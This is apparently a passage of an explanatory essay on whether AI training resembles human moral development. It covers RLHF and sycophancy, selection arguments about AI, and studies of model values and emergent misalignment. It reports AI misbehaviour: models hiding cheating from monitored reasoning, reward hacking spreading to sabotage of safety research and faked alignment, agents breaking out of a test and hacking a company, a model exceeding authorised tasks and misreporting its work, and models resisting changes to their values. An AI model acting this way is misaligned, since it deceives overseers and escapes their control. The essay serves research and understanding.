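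Finding the mechanism behind moral motives could eventually tell us more than counting the species that have them. If moral motives are rare in the universe, most species that have them probably got them through something unusual, such as a brain circuit that hardly ever evolves. If they are common, they probably come from something that many minds share, such as a general way of learning. In either case, these species would ask where morality comes from, but they would find different mechanisms when they examined their own brains. Evidence for Millidge's theory that concern is a side effect of ordinary reward learning would therefore suggest that moral motives are common. Evidence for a special circuit like the one Byrnes proposes would give us less reason to think so, unless similar circuits turned out to have evolved several times.

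## How does training on human feedback compare with the way people acquire morals?

Researchers are still looking for the mechanism that makes people care about one another. They know much more about how a chatbot learns to behave, because engineers wrote the training program and can say exactly what it rewards. Learning from human feedback, the best-known part of that program, looks a little like raising a child, since other people's approval changes how the learner behaves.

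### From text to chatbot

A company building a helpful chatbot starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. The result, a base model, can continue almost any text. But if you type "What is the capital of Peru?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Chile?", as in a list of quiz questions, instead of answering.

Next, engineers train it on example answers written by people or other chatbots until it reliably answers questions. It then writes two answers to each of many questions, and human raters choose the one they prefer.

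Raters can't read everything a chatbot will ever write, so engineers train a learned reward model to predict their choices. This second network gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines its prediction:

*chance that a rater prefers A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)*

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a difference of 1.1 means a 75% chance. To train the reward model, engineers measure how badly it predicted each choice:

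*loss = −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer)*

If the scores are 1.1 apart, the loss is 0.29 when the rater chooses the higher-scoring answer and 1.39 when the rater chooses the other one. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss, so if three quarters of raters prefer A, the scores should end up about 1.1 apart.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model can be badly wrong about text unlike anything the raters saw, so engineers also subtract a penalty when the chatbot drifts too far from the earlier model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the result of doing this perfectly (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback):

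*new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)*

The number β is larger when engineers push harder for high scores. Suppose the chatbot was at first equally likely to give answers A and B, and A scores 1.1 more than B. If β is 1, the chatbot will now give A 75% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred A. If β is 3, it will give A 96% of the time. Hard training can therefore make the chatbot almost always give an answer that a quarter of raters didn't prefer.

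Before companies built chatbots using reward models, researchers used one to train a program that summarises text, as *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) describes. By 2025 and 2026, developers were combining human feedback with several other methods. Some train the chatbot directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents that describe how their models should behave. Another AI model can judge answers against such principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. For mathematics and programming, developers often use automatic checks, such as running the chatbot's code to see whether it works, but no such check exists for whether a reply was kind.

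### A chatbot and a child

| | A child | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the reward? | Her own brain, and the people around her | Raters, other AI models and automatic checks that a company selects |
| What does the reward respond to? | What she does, and also what she thinks and feels | Mostly what the chatbot writes |
| What existed before training? | Some inborn social tendencies, but no words | A model of much of what people have written, including about right and wrong |
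| Does the learner need other people? | Yes, for food, comfort and company | Not in any way that it can feel, as far as anyone knows |
| Who enforces norms afterwards? | Friends, employers, strangers and the police, for life | Mainly the company, by monitoring and retraining it |

Toddlers will pick up a dropped clothes peg for a stranger years before they can discuss why people should help one another. A base model, by contrast, can already explain several moral theories before feedback training begins. Feedback training may therefore have to teach less than parents do, because it can bring out a considerate character that the model has already learned to imitate. But the model has also read a lot about con artists, so training could instead bring out a character that only pretends to be considerate.

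Parents also give reasons. When a boy pushes his sister over, his father may tell him to look at her face and see that he has hurt her. The psychologist Martin Hoffman called this induction. Children whose parents often do this tend to be more considerate, although considerate children may also be easier to reason with. A rater's choice between two answers doesn't include a reason, so the reward model has to infer from thousands of choices whether raters liked an answer for its accuracy, friendliness or length. Written principles supply some of these reasons.

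A child can feel terrible about something nobody saw her do. Raters can't reward or punish a chatbot's thoughts in this way, although many models now write out some reasoning before they answer, and engineers could reward that too. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried penalising a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating on a programming task. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it. Parents who punish a child for admitting that she hates her brother similarly risk teaching her to hide the feeling.

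Other people keep correcting a child long after her parents have finished. If she cheats at marbles, the other children may refuse to play with her that same afternoon. A chatbot that insults users usually doesn't change until the company trains a new version. The company's mistakes also spread further than a parent's, because the same chatbot may talk to millions of people, whereas each family makes its own mistakes.

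### Concern or the pursuit of approval?

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what it thinks of her plan to open a café. If the plan is good, a chatbot that cared about her and one that only wanted her approval would both praise it. If she has forgotten to include the rent, the chatbot that cared about her would tell her, while the one that only wanted her approval would praise the plan anyway, unless it expected her to notice the mistake.

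Raters who check the sums will reward the warning about the rent. Both chatbots would then learn to give it, one because it helps her and the other because it scores well. Raters who don't check may reward the praise, which could teach even a well-meaning chatbot to flatter. In either case, the raters can't tell from their choices which kind of chatbot they are training. The two would behave differently only where the raters can't tell good advice from bad, so the raters couldn't correct the difference. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention and moral blind spots among the reasons why human judges give misleading feedback.

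A chatbot might also have neither motive. It could have picked up a habit of agreeing, much as some people say "absolutely" without thinking about whether they agree.

Parents have the same problem with children, but they can leave the room and find out whether the child still obeys. In 1995 Grazyna Kochanska and Nazan Aksan studied young children whose mothers had told them not to touch some attractive toys. Children who obeyed willingly and children who obeyed only because their mothers kept reminding them could both look obedient while their mothers were there. Those who obeyed willingly were more likely to leave the toys alone when nobody was watching.

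Children also don't treat all rules as matters of approval. In 1981 Judith Smetana asked nursery-school children about acts such as hitting another child and putting toys away in the wrong place. They tended to say that hitting would be wrong even if the school had no rule against it, but that misplacing toys would be wrong only if there was a rule. A child who cared only about pleasing the teacher shouldn't make that distinction, though she might be thinking of what her parents would say.

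Batson separated concern from selfish motives by letting people get the selfish benefit without helping. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a situation where bad advice pleases the user and nobody will find out. That is hard to arrange, because the experimenters have to know what the good advice is, and the chatbot mustn't recognise the test. Studies of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) use a simpler conflict, in which the user says something false and the chatbot can't both agree and be right.

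### How much do chatbots flatter?

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback.

Shapira and colleagues worked out that training should make a chatbot more sycophantic if answers that agree with a user's false belief tend to score higher than answers that correct it. They had a model write 64 answers of each kind to questions that included a false belief, then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The correcting answers scored higher on average for most questions, but the agreeing answers scored higher for roughly 30% to 40% of them.

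They also tested what happens when a program generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates increased, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the other questions. Selecting for high scores could therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on what the scores favoured.

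How much training changes a chatbot also depends on how it behaved before. Suppose β is 1 and every answer that agrees with a false belief scores 1.1 more than every answer that corrects it. A chatbot that agreed 20% of the time before training will agree 43% of the time afterward, while one that agreed 1% of the time will reach only 3%.

Whether a reward model learns to favour flattery depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer it, so strong preferences count for much more than weak ones. The model can therefore learn flattery even if raters don't prefer it in most cases, and may not learn it even if a majority do. Suppose that in nine out of ten pairs, 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user, and in the tenth only 1% do, perhaps because it endorses a dangerous dose of a drug. The log-odds for the first nine pairs add up to about 3.6 and the tenth subtracts about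 4.6, so on average the reward model will favour correcting the user.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices to see whether people prefer flattery. They used an AI judge to rate how far each answer agreed with the user and whether agreeing was appropriate. In one check, the judge matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

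| Who made the choices | Chosen answer agreed more | Chosen answer agreed less | Gap | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Visitors to a public website (Chatbot Arena) | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points | 23.4 points |
| People in five countries, in a study of diverse values (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points | −2.3 points |

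In the remaining cases, the two answers agreed with the user equally. The preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right, and agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. But visitors to the public website strongly preferred answers that agreed with their bad moral claims, while people in the third study slightly preferred answers that challenged such claims. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who judge answers to their own questions reward agreement more, because they often believe the mistake in the question. The website's figure fits that explanation, but the three collections differ in too many other ways to test it.

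Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested AI feedback. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble, including empathy and supportiveness, had an AI judge turn them into marking schemes, and used these to train a small language model. Schemes that emphasised a value led to inappropriate agreement about 3 percentage points more often than schemes that played it down. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions. The effect was small, and they tested only one model, but it is a problem for anyone hoping to train a caring chatbot by having another AI reward empathy. The judge partly rewarded responses for sounding empathetic, and agreeing with people is one way to sound empathetic.

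Putting a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, even though it involved no training. It raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models.

Feedback training isn't the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model versions from five families, ranging from base models to finished chatbots, on multiple-choice questions. They sometimes added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They measured how strongly a model preferred its own answer and how far the added sentence shifted that preference. Both measurements matter because a confident model may keep its answer even when the user's opinion has influenced it as much as it influenced a less confident model that switched.

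The base models already gave weight to such claims, and more weight to a professor's than to those of somebody who is usually wrong. That is sensible to learn from human writing, since professors do tend to know more about their subject. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training dropped correct answers more often than its base model did. If the user named another answer, most of the models with further training gave up high-confidence answers almost as readily as low-confidence ones. Somebody weighing the evidence would defend the high-confidence answers harder.

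Some of the models that gave in had been trained on example answers but not yet on anyone's preferences. So rewarding approval can't be the whole explanation, unless the examples came from chatbots that had learned to please. A model can also learn to apologise and back down by copying assistants that do.

Developers can subtract points for agreeing with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but applying it requires a program that reliably detects agreement, and people can agree by leaving things out. The penalty also wouldn't show what motivates a chatbot, because one motivated by approval would still correct people if corrections were approved.

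### Dogs, aeroplanes and selfish machines

Companies also choose which models to release, copy and build on, and this choice resembles breeding. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI systems with undesirable traits. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals differ, their differences affect how many copies they leave, and the copies resemble the originals. AI systems meet all three conditions. Selection usually produces selfish creatures, and Hendrycks doubts that kinship or reciprocity would make advanced AI kind to people, since it wouldn't be related to us and would eventually have little to gain from our help.

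In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the three conditions, but point out that cocker spaniels do too. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and they have often chosen gentle, obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution produces selfishness because nobody is choosing which animals breed. AI developers do choose which models to keep, and they have good reason to reject one that disobeys them. Belyaev's foxes show how quickly this kind of selection can work.

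A domesticated animal or AI system can still be dangerous, and Boudry and Friederich don't claim otherwise. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Docility also doesn't amount to moral motivation, since an obedient dog will guard its owner's van even if the owner is a burglar.

They use air travel to answer the point about competition. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash and governments regulate the industry. The comparison works best for failures that customers notice and dislike. A crash is obvious, but someone whose chatbot praises a bad business plan may recommend the chatbot to friends. Market selection could therefore make chatbots steadily less insulting but do little to reduce flattery.

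The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels worry that people who breed AI systems will lose control of them. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people decide which systems get copied, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without anyone deciding. Breeding wheat for bigger ears doesn't make it harder to control, but breeding AI systems for intelligence might, because people control animals by being cleverer than they are. Many users and companies can also copy and modify freely available models, and some will select for things like holding people's attention.

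Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. Having many breeders is also normal, since thousands of farmers and hunters produced the different kinds of dog. If somebody selects a chatbot for addictiveness, the harm comes from that person's greed, as it does with cigarettes. This is a fair answer to the claim that such chatbots would evolve selfishness, but the people who get addicted are still harmed. Chess programs are also a weak example, because they can only choose chess moves.

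In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller and colleagues add that AI developers can judge a system only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare disasters. Suppose a model does something terrible in one out of 10,000 conversations. A company that tests it in 5,000 conversations has a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the model then has a million conversations a day, it will do something terrible in about 100 of them. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders knew nothing about genes either. That is true, but each breeder had only a few dogs to watch, and no single dog could cause harm in a million homes at once.

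A clever system might also work out what its breeders want and hide its faults. Boudry and Friederich object that the system would already have to be selfish to do this, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. That seems right about selection, but feedback training could create the initial motive to hide faults if it taught a model to pursue approval for its own sake.

Everybody in this dispute agrees that AI systems which copied themselves without supervision would be dangerous. Boudry compares them to domestic animals that have gone feral. He thinks this hasn't happened yet, and that today's systems have no drives and would sit idle forever if nobody asked them anything. One of his readers pointed out that in July 2026 some OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Somebody had given those agents a task, so the incident doesn't refute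 him. But it shows that a system without a wild animal's drives can still do serious harm that nobody asked for.

Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, dislikes all such comparisons with biology. Engineers are responsible for what they build, unlike evolution, which nobody is responsible for, and talk of AI "evolving" can make people forget that.

### Parking fines

Perhaps this attention to motives is misplaced, because society doesn't depend on everyone having good ones. When you hire a builder, you may know nothing about his character, so you rely on the contract, the building inspector and the builder's concern for his reputation. Economists call the difficulty of getting someone to act on your behalf a principal-agent problem. *Positive AI* (2023) notes that researchers have described AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, in the same terms.

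New York's parking fines show how much institutions can change behaviour. Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations could ignore these fines without real consequence. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that diplomats from some countries, such as Norway and Sweden, left none unpaid, while those from Kuwait averaged almost 250 unpaid fines each per year. After the city began taking away offenders' diplomatic number plates, unpaid fines fell by about 98%. The Norwegians evidently didn't need the threat, so inner norms matter. But the threat changed far more behaviour in a few months than any attempt to improve the other diplomats' characters could have.

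Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, say that social norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to delegate tasks to people, and that AI systems aren't yet subject to them. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021) suggests studying how governments and companies keep themselves in line with human needs, and demanding similar features in powerful AI systems. For example, a bank may require two people to approve a large payment. It could apply the same rule to an AI agent without knowing the agent's motives.

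Other institutions would transfer badly to AI. Threatening to take away diplomats' number plates worked because the diplomats wanted to keep them, but nobody knows whether a chatbot would mind losing anything. Its developers do have things to lose, so fines and lawsuits can work on them instead. Rules about payments protect only against a system that can't get round them, and a bank gains nothing by requiring two signatures if both signatories are copies of the same model.

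Building inspectors can take bribes, like the selfish police officer in the previous section, so institutions still depend on good motives. If AI systems take over much of the inspecting, their motives will matter as much as human inspectors' motives do now.

### Scouts and ducklings again

A company that publishes principles and trains a chatbot to follow them is using explicit design, like the scout leader on the opening section's scale of design. A company that only collects whichever answers people prefer is closer to the farmer breeding dogs. Training on automatic checks is like giving the foragers points for food.

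Flattery is harder to classify. OpenAI didn't want it, just as the farmer didn't want a dog that guards ducklings. But users' approval rewarded the flattery, while nothing had rewarded the dog for guarding the duckling.

Most chatbots have been through several of these kinds of training, starting from a base model that learned from human writing. People who already had morals wrote that text, though nobody chose each moral idea in it. If a chatbot turned out to care about its users, it would be a poor example of caring that arose without design, because its developers would have been trying to produce at least the appearance of caring. It would also have started with millions of human descriptions of caring.

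## Do language models hold values that nobody specified?

Preferences that developers didn't intend, like the sheepdog's interest in the orphaned duckling, would be better evidence that values can arise without design than the consideration for users that chatbots are trained to show. But a language model can write that it prefers something without wanting anything, so researchers need a way to tell whether its stated preferences reflect values.

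In a language model, a value that nobody specified would be a preference that nobody trained it to have. The preference would stay the same when somebody reworded the question, affect what the model does even when that means giving something up, and extend to situations absent from its training. A dog would meet the same criteria if it guarded a duckling in the yard, in the field and in the rain, left its dinner to do so, and also guarded an orphaned gosling, though it had never seen one before, all without any reward from the farmer.

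### Kayaks, asteroids and lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from getting a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first.

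They then looked for a set of scores, or utilities, that would explain the choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ, with some random variation σ² around it:

*chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))*

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If a kayak's score averages 1.5, a parrot's averages 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the number in brackets is 1, so the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time. If no set of scores predicts a model's choices well, the choices don't come from a single ranking.

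The scores predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Larger models also had circular preferences less often, such as preferring a kayak to a parrot, a parrot to a horse and a horse to a kayak. Random choices would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models' choices were circular less than 1% of the time. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

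Some of the preferences were unwelcome. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Larger models also tended to choose against outcomes in which their values changed. More reassuringly, they were more opposed to AI gaining power by force. Probably no company trained a model to rank lives by nationality, and GPT-4o may deny ranking them this way if asked directly.

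"Ten to one" sounds more precise than it is. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each country's utilities, where *N* is the number of lives saved:

*utility = a × ln(N) + b*

If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is e^(difference in *b* ÷ *a*). With variances of 0.5 again, a model that chose one Japanese life over one American life 99% of the time would have an exchange rate of ten to one if *a* were 1, and so would a model that did so only 59% of the time if *a* were 0.1. The second model's choices hardly depend on the number of lives, so it takes many lives to outweigh even a faint preference.

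### Adding a neutral answer

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the nationality result by letting GPT-4o rate its preference on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the middle for 100% of the country pairs. When the researchers removed that option, it ranked the countries unequally again.

This makes it hard to believe that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person. But it doesn't show that the model is impartial, because "no preference" is also the answer a company would want it to give. Many people who sincerely say that nationality doesn't matter still give more to charities at home.

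The same researchers found that superficial changes to survey questions, such as reversing the order of the answers, often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Mazeika and colleagues had tested similar changes, including typing errors, different option labels and translation into other languages, and the models' rankings stayed much the same. They think a model that answers "A" to a particular question in both orders is showing indifference, since averaging over the orders made the utilities fit better. But a model that answers "A" to every question has no preferences to measure, and *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found this behaviour in a small Llama model, though it found little or no order bias in GPT-4o.

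In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues changed the task instead of the wording. They had five models make the same kinds of choices either as standalone questions or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The correlation is this high partly because the list included extremes such as nuclear war, which nearly any ranking would put near the bottom.

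The details changed much more. On average, 61% of the outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes the largest exchange rate was about 2.5 times the smallest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It didn't do so for any region in the news, Reddit or neutral contexts. Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its prediction of what the user wanted to read.

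Models' stated values can also differ from their choices. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared the values that two models said they prioritised with the values they favoured in written dilemmas. The correlation was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the two rankings were, if anything, opposed. The choices in the dilemmas were more consistent than the direct answers. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values in models' short answers and those in their long ones.

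People would not do perfectly on these tests either. Participants in John List's dictator games stopped giving money away once he also allowed them to take some, though presumably their values hadn't changed. The models' broad rankings seem stable enough to count as preferences of some kind, but their exchange rates don't.

### Working for a good cause

A preference that never affects what a model does isn't much of a motive. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models made coherent choices between outcomes. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each task was part of a competition, and if the model won, a sponsor would fund a particular cause. Three other language models judged the results without knowing which cause would be funded.

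| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the work from the first |
|---|---|
| A cause the model had ranked high, or one it had ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do especially well, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" at the task, or "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, or no cause | 40.5% |

The models could do better work when asked to, but they didn't do better work for causes they had ranked highly. The last row suggests that the purpose of the work did make some difference. But the researchers chose harmful causes that companies had probably trained the models to avoid, so this result could come from explicit design.

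Other studies found larger effects on behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that when a task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. Perhaps a preference can affect whether a model gives up without affecting how well it writes.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) tested whether models would spend more coins to visit the simulated room they preferred, out of four with different content. When all the rooms cost the same, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the room with its favourite topic 55% of the time. This fell to 28% when that room cost ten times as much as the one it liked least. For Claude Opus 4, the share fell only from 42% to 36%. A model that cared only about saving coins would almost never have chosen the expensive room. But a model that ignored the prices, or chose at random, would also have chosen it fairly often, so these figures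 are only modest evidence of a motive.

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. They avoided long tasks more when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

A company has no obvious reason to train a chatbot to dislike alphabetical order, so this dislike is a good candidate for a preference nobody specified. But human writing contains many complaints about boring work, and a model could have learned the attitude from them without finding anything boring.

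### From bad car advice to bank robbery

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security holes. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an unintended effect that researchers call emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the same kind of insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misalignment then largely disappeared. So the code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment, and it mattered whether the model appeared to be deceiving somebody or helping a student.

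Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that other kinds of bad answers have the same effect (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on good or bad answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then tested it on 44 questions that might bring out malicious or unethical answers. Bad advice on any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, but good advice didn't. For example, a version trained on bad car advice answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

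Training on bad advice had much the same effect on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, so backfiring safety training can't be the whole explanation. The effect also appeared in another model, o3-mini, when the researchers rewarded it for being wrong instead of giving it bad answers to copy. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could already produce the broader misbehaviour easily, and that training only had to bring it out.

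References to a "bad boy persona" appeared in some of the models' written reasoning. Wang and colleagues looked for something like this inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a network's activity into many separate patterns, or features. From 2.1 million features, they found ten that controlled misalignment especially well. They called the most effective one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

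Later studies found similar features in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, strengthened individual features in four freely available models and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the models learned what a villain is like from human writing, and that fine-tuning on bad advice pushed them towards that character.

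A rival explanation is that the breadth is an accident of training. The changes that help a model write insecure code may also disturb unrelated parts of its behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this by first finding a small set of persona directions that existed before fine-tuning:

| What the researchers did with the persona directions | Broadly misaligned answers |
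|---|---|
| Left them alone during fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Removed them from the model's activity during fine-tuning | 0% |
| Removed them only from the changes that training made to the model | 26.6% |
| Added them to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned | Up to 45.4% |

Blocking the changes in those directions did not help, which suggests that the misalignment was not just a side effect of them. Whether the persona was active while the model was learning did affect the misalignment.

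The model's state before fine-tuning also seems to affect which answers become misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answer would be afterward.

### Permission to cheat

Companies train models on programming tasks with automatic checks, and a model sometimes finds a way to pass the check without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when this works. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to exploit flawed tasks also reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their trainers' aims.

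The Anthropic researchers largely prevented this by telling the model, during training, that exploiting the tasks was acceptable. The model still learned to exploit them, but the misconduct didn't spread. Similarly, a boy who tackles his friends in a rugby match isn't learning to be a bully, though he would be if he tackled them in a school corridor.

Jose and Stastny got the same result with a Llama model and 103 programming problems whose incorrect tests encouraged cheating. Models given permission to cheat ended up about as well behaved as models that never learned to cheat. The method may not always work, because another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit. When Wang and colleagues studied cheating on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment.

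Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model permission in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating on such tasks as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view, defended it in debates and approved more of its own cheating. But when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

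The model's statements about cheating therefore poorly predicted how learning to cheat would change it. Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because the model already associated cheating with bad behaviour, and that the documents may even have strengthened that association. When they used documents to link cheating with particular ethical views previously unconnected to it, models that learned to cheat did take on those views.

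### Can good conduct spread?

A little good advice might improve a model's conduct in general, just as a little bad advice can worsen it. Wang and colleagues found something like this when they fine-tuned a misaligned model on harmless examples. About 200 examples were enough to remove the misalignment, even when they weren't about ethics. But the fine-tuning restored a character that OpenAI had already put a lot of effort into training, so it doesn't show that good conduct would spread in a model that had never had much of it.

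Another approach starts earlier, in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI, which made them less misaligned to begin with. But fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips made them as extreme as the other models. Jose and Stastny cite a study by Korbak and colleagues in which the benefits of similar training often disappeared with further training and didn't carry over to more realistic tests.

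Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members were also played by a language model. On questions the model hadn't seen, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73% to 91%, and it became less politically biased. Trained preferences can therefore extend to new questions, but the researchers chose these preferences, so this is a case of explicit design.

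Bad conduct may seem to spread more easily than good conduct partly because the experiments start with models that already behave well. A commercial chatbot rarely suggests robbing a bank, so training it on good car advice can hardly make it do so less often. A fairer comparison would start with a model that behaves badly about half the time, train it on either good or bad advice about one subject, and see which has more effect on its behavior elsewhere.

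Companies have much more control over training than researchers have in these small experiments, but they can't rely on getting the values they want either. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI dropped the planned release in September 2026 after the model exceeded its authorised tasks in tests and sometimes misreported what it had done.

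### Values, characters and habits

There are at least three ways to interpret a language model's apparent values. The model may have formed values of its own during training. It may be playing a character that it learned from human writing. Or it may have only habits of speech that reflect nothing more general.

| | Its own values | A character | Habits of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the task or wording changes | Preferences stay much the same | They change if the new task suggests a different character | They change unpredictably |
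| If acting on a preference has a cost | The model often pays it | The model pays it if the character would | The cost matters only if training covered similar cases |
| If fine-tuning changes one behaviour | Other behaviour that serves the same value changes | Many traits of a recognisable character change together | Only similar answers change |
| Inside the model | Something represents how good outcomes are, and changing it changes what the model does | Something represents the character, and changing it changes many behaviours | No single thing controls unrelated behaviours |

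The third interpretation explains why models wrote no better for causes they had ranked highly, and why allowing a neutral answer made the ranking of nationalities disappear. But under this interpretation it is hard to explain why a habit of writing insecure code would lead to advice about robbing banks, and even harder to explain why presenting the code as course material prevents this.

Both results make sense if the model has taken on a character. Someone who secretly gives customers dangerous code is probably dishonest in other ways, while a teacher who shows students the same code probably isn't. A character would also explain why permission to cheat makes a difference, and why a model's preferences shift when it writes a Reddit post instead of a news article.

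The main internal evidence that language models hold values comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, more accurately in larger models. But any model trained on enough human writing should represent what people prefer, such as getting a kayak over being hit by an asteroid. A con artist can likewise know what a widower values without sharing those values. Finding such information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it to make decisions.

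The persona experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers changed the features and saw the behaviour change. But strengthening a feature can push a network into a state it would never reach by itself, and researchers choose names like "toxic persona" after looking at the text that activates a feature, so a name could be misleading. The experiments also show how a model goes wrong, but not why an ordinary chatbot avoids alphabetical order. Researchers could test that by looking for a feature that makes models avoid tedious work, weakening it, and checking whether the models then choose such work even when they have to give something up to do it.

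On any of these interpretations, much of the content of the models' values probably comes from human writing. Larger models have more similar preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because they learn from much the same text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models favour different moral words depending on which base model their developers started from. So a reward model, which is supposed to represent the raters' values, also retains some values from pretraining.

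Playing a character could still amount to having values. If a model played the same character in every conversation and pursued the same aims even when that meant giving something else up, it would be hard to say what it lacked, except perhaps feelings. Present models seem less stable than that. Training GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of insecure code can make it malicious, and training it on about 200 harmless examples can change it back, whereas few people's characters change that much after a few weeks of work.
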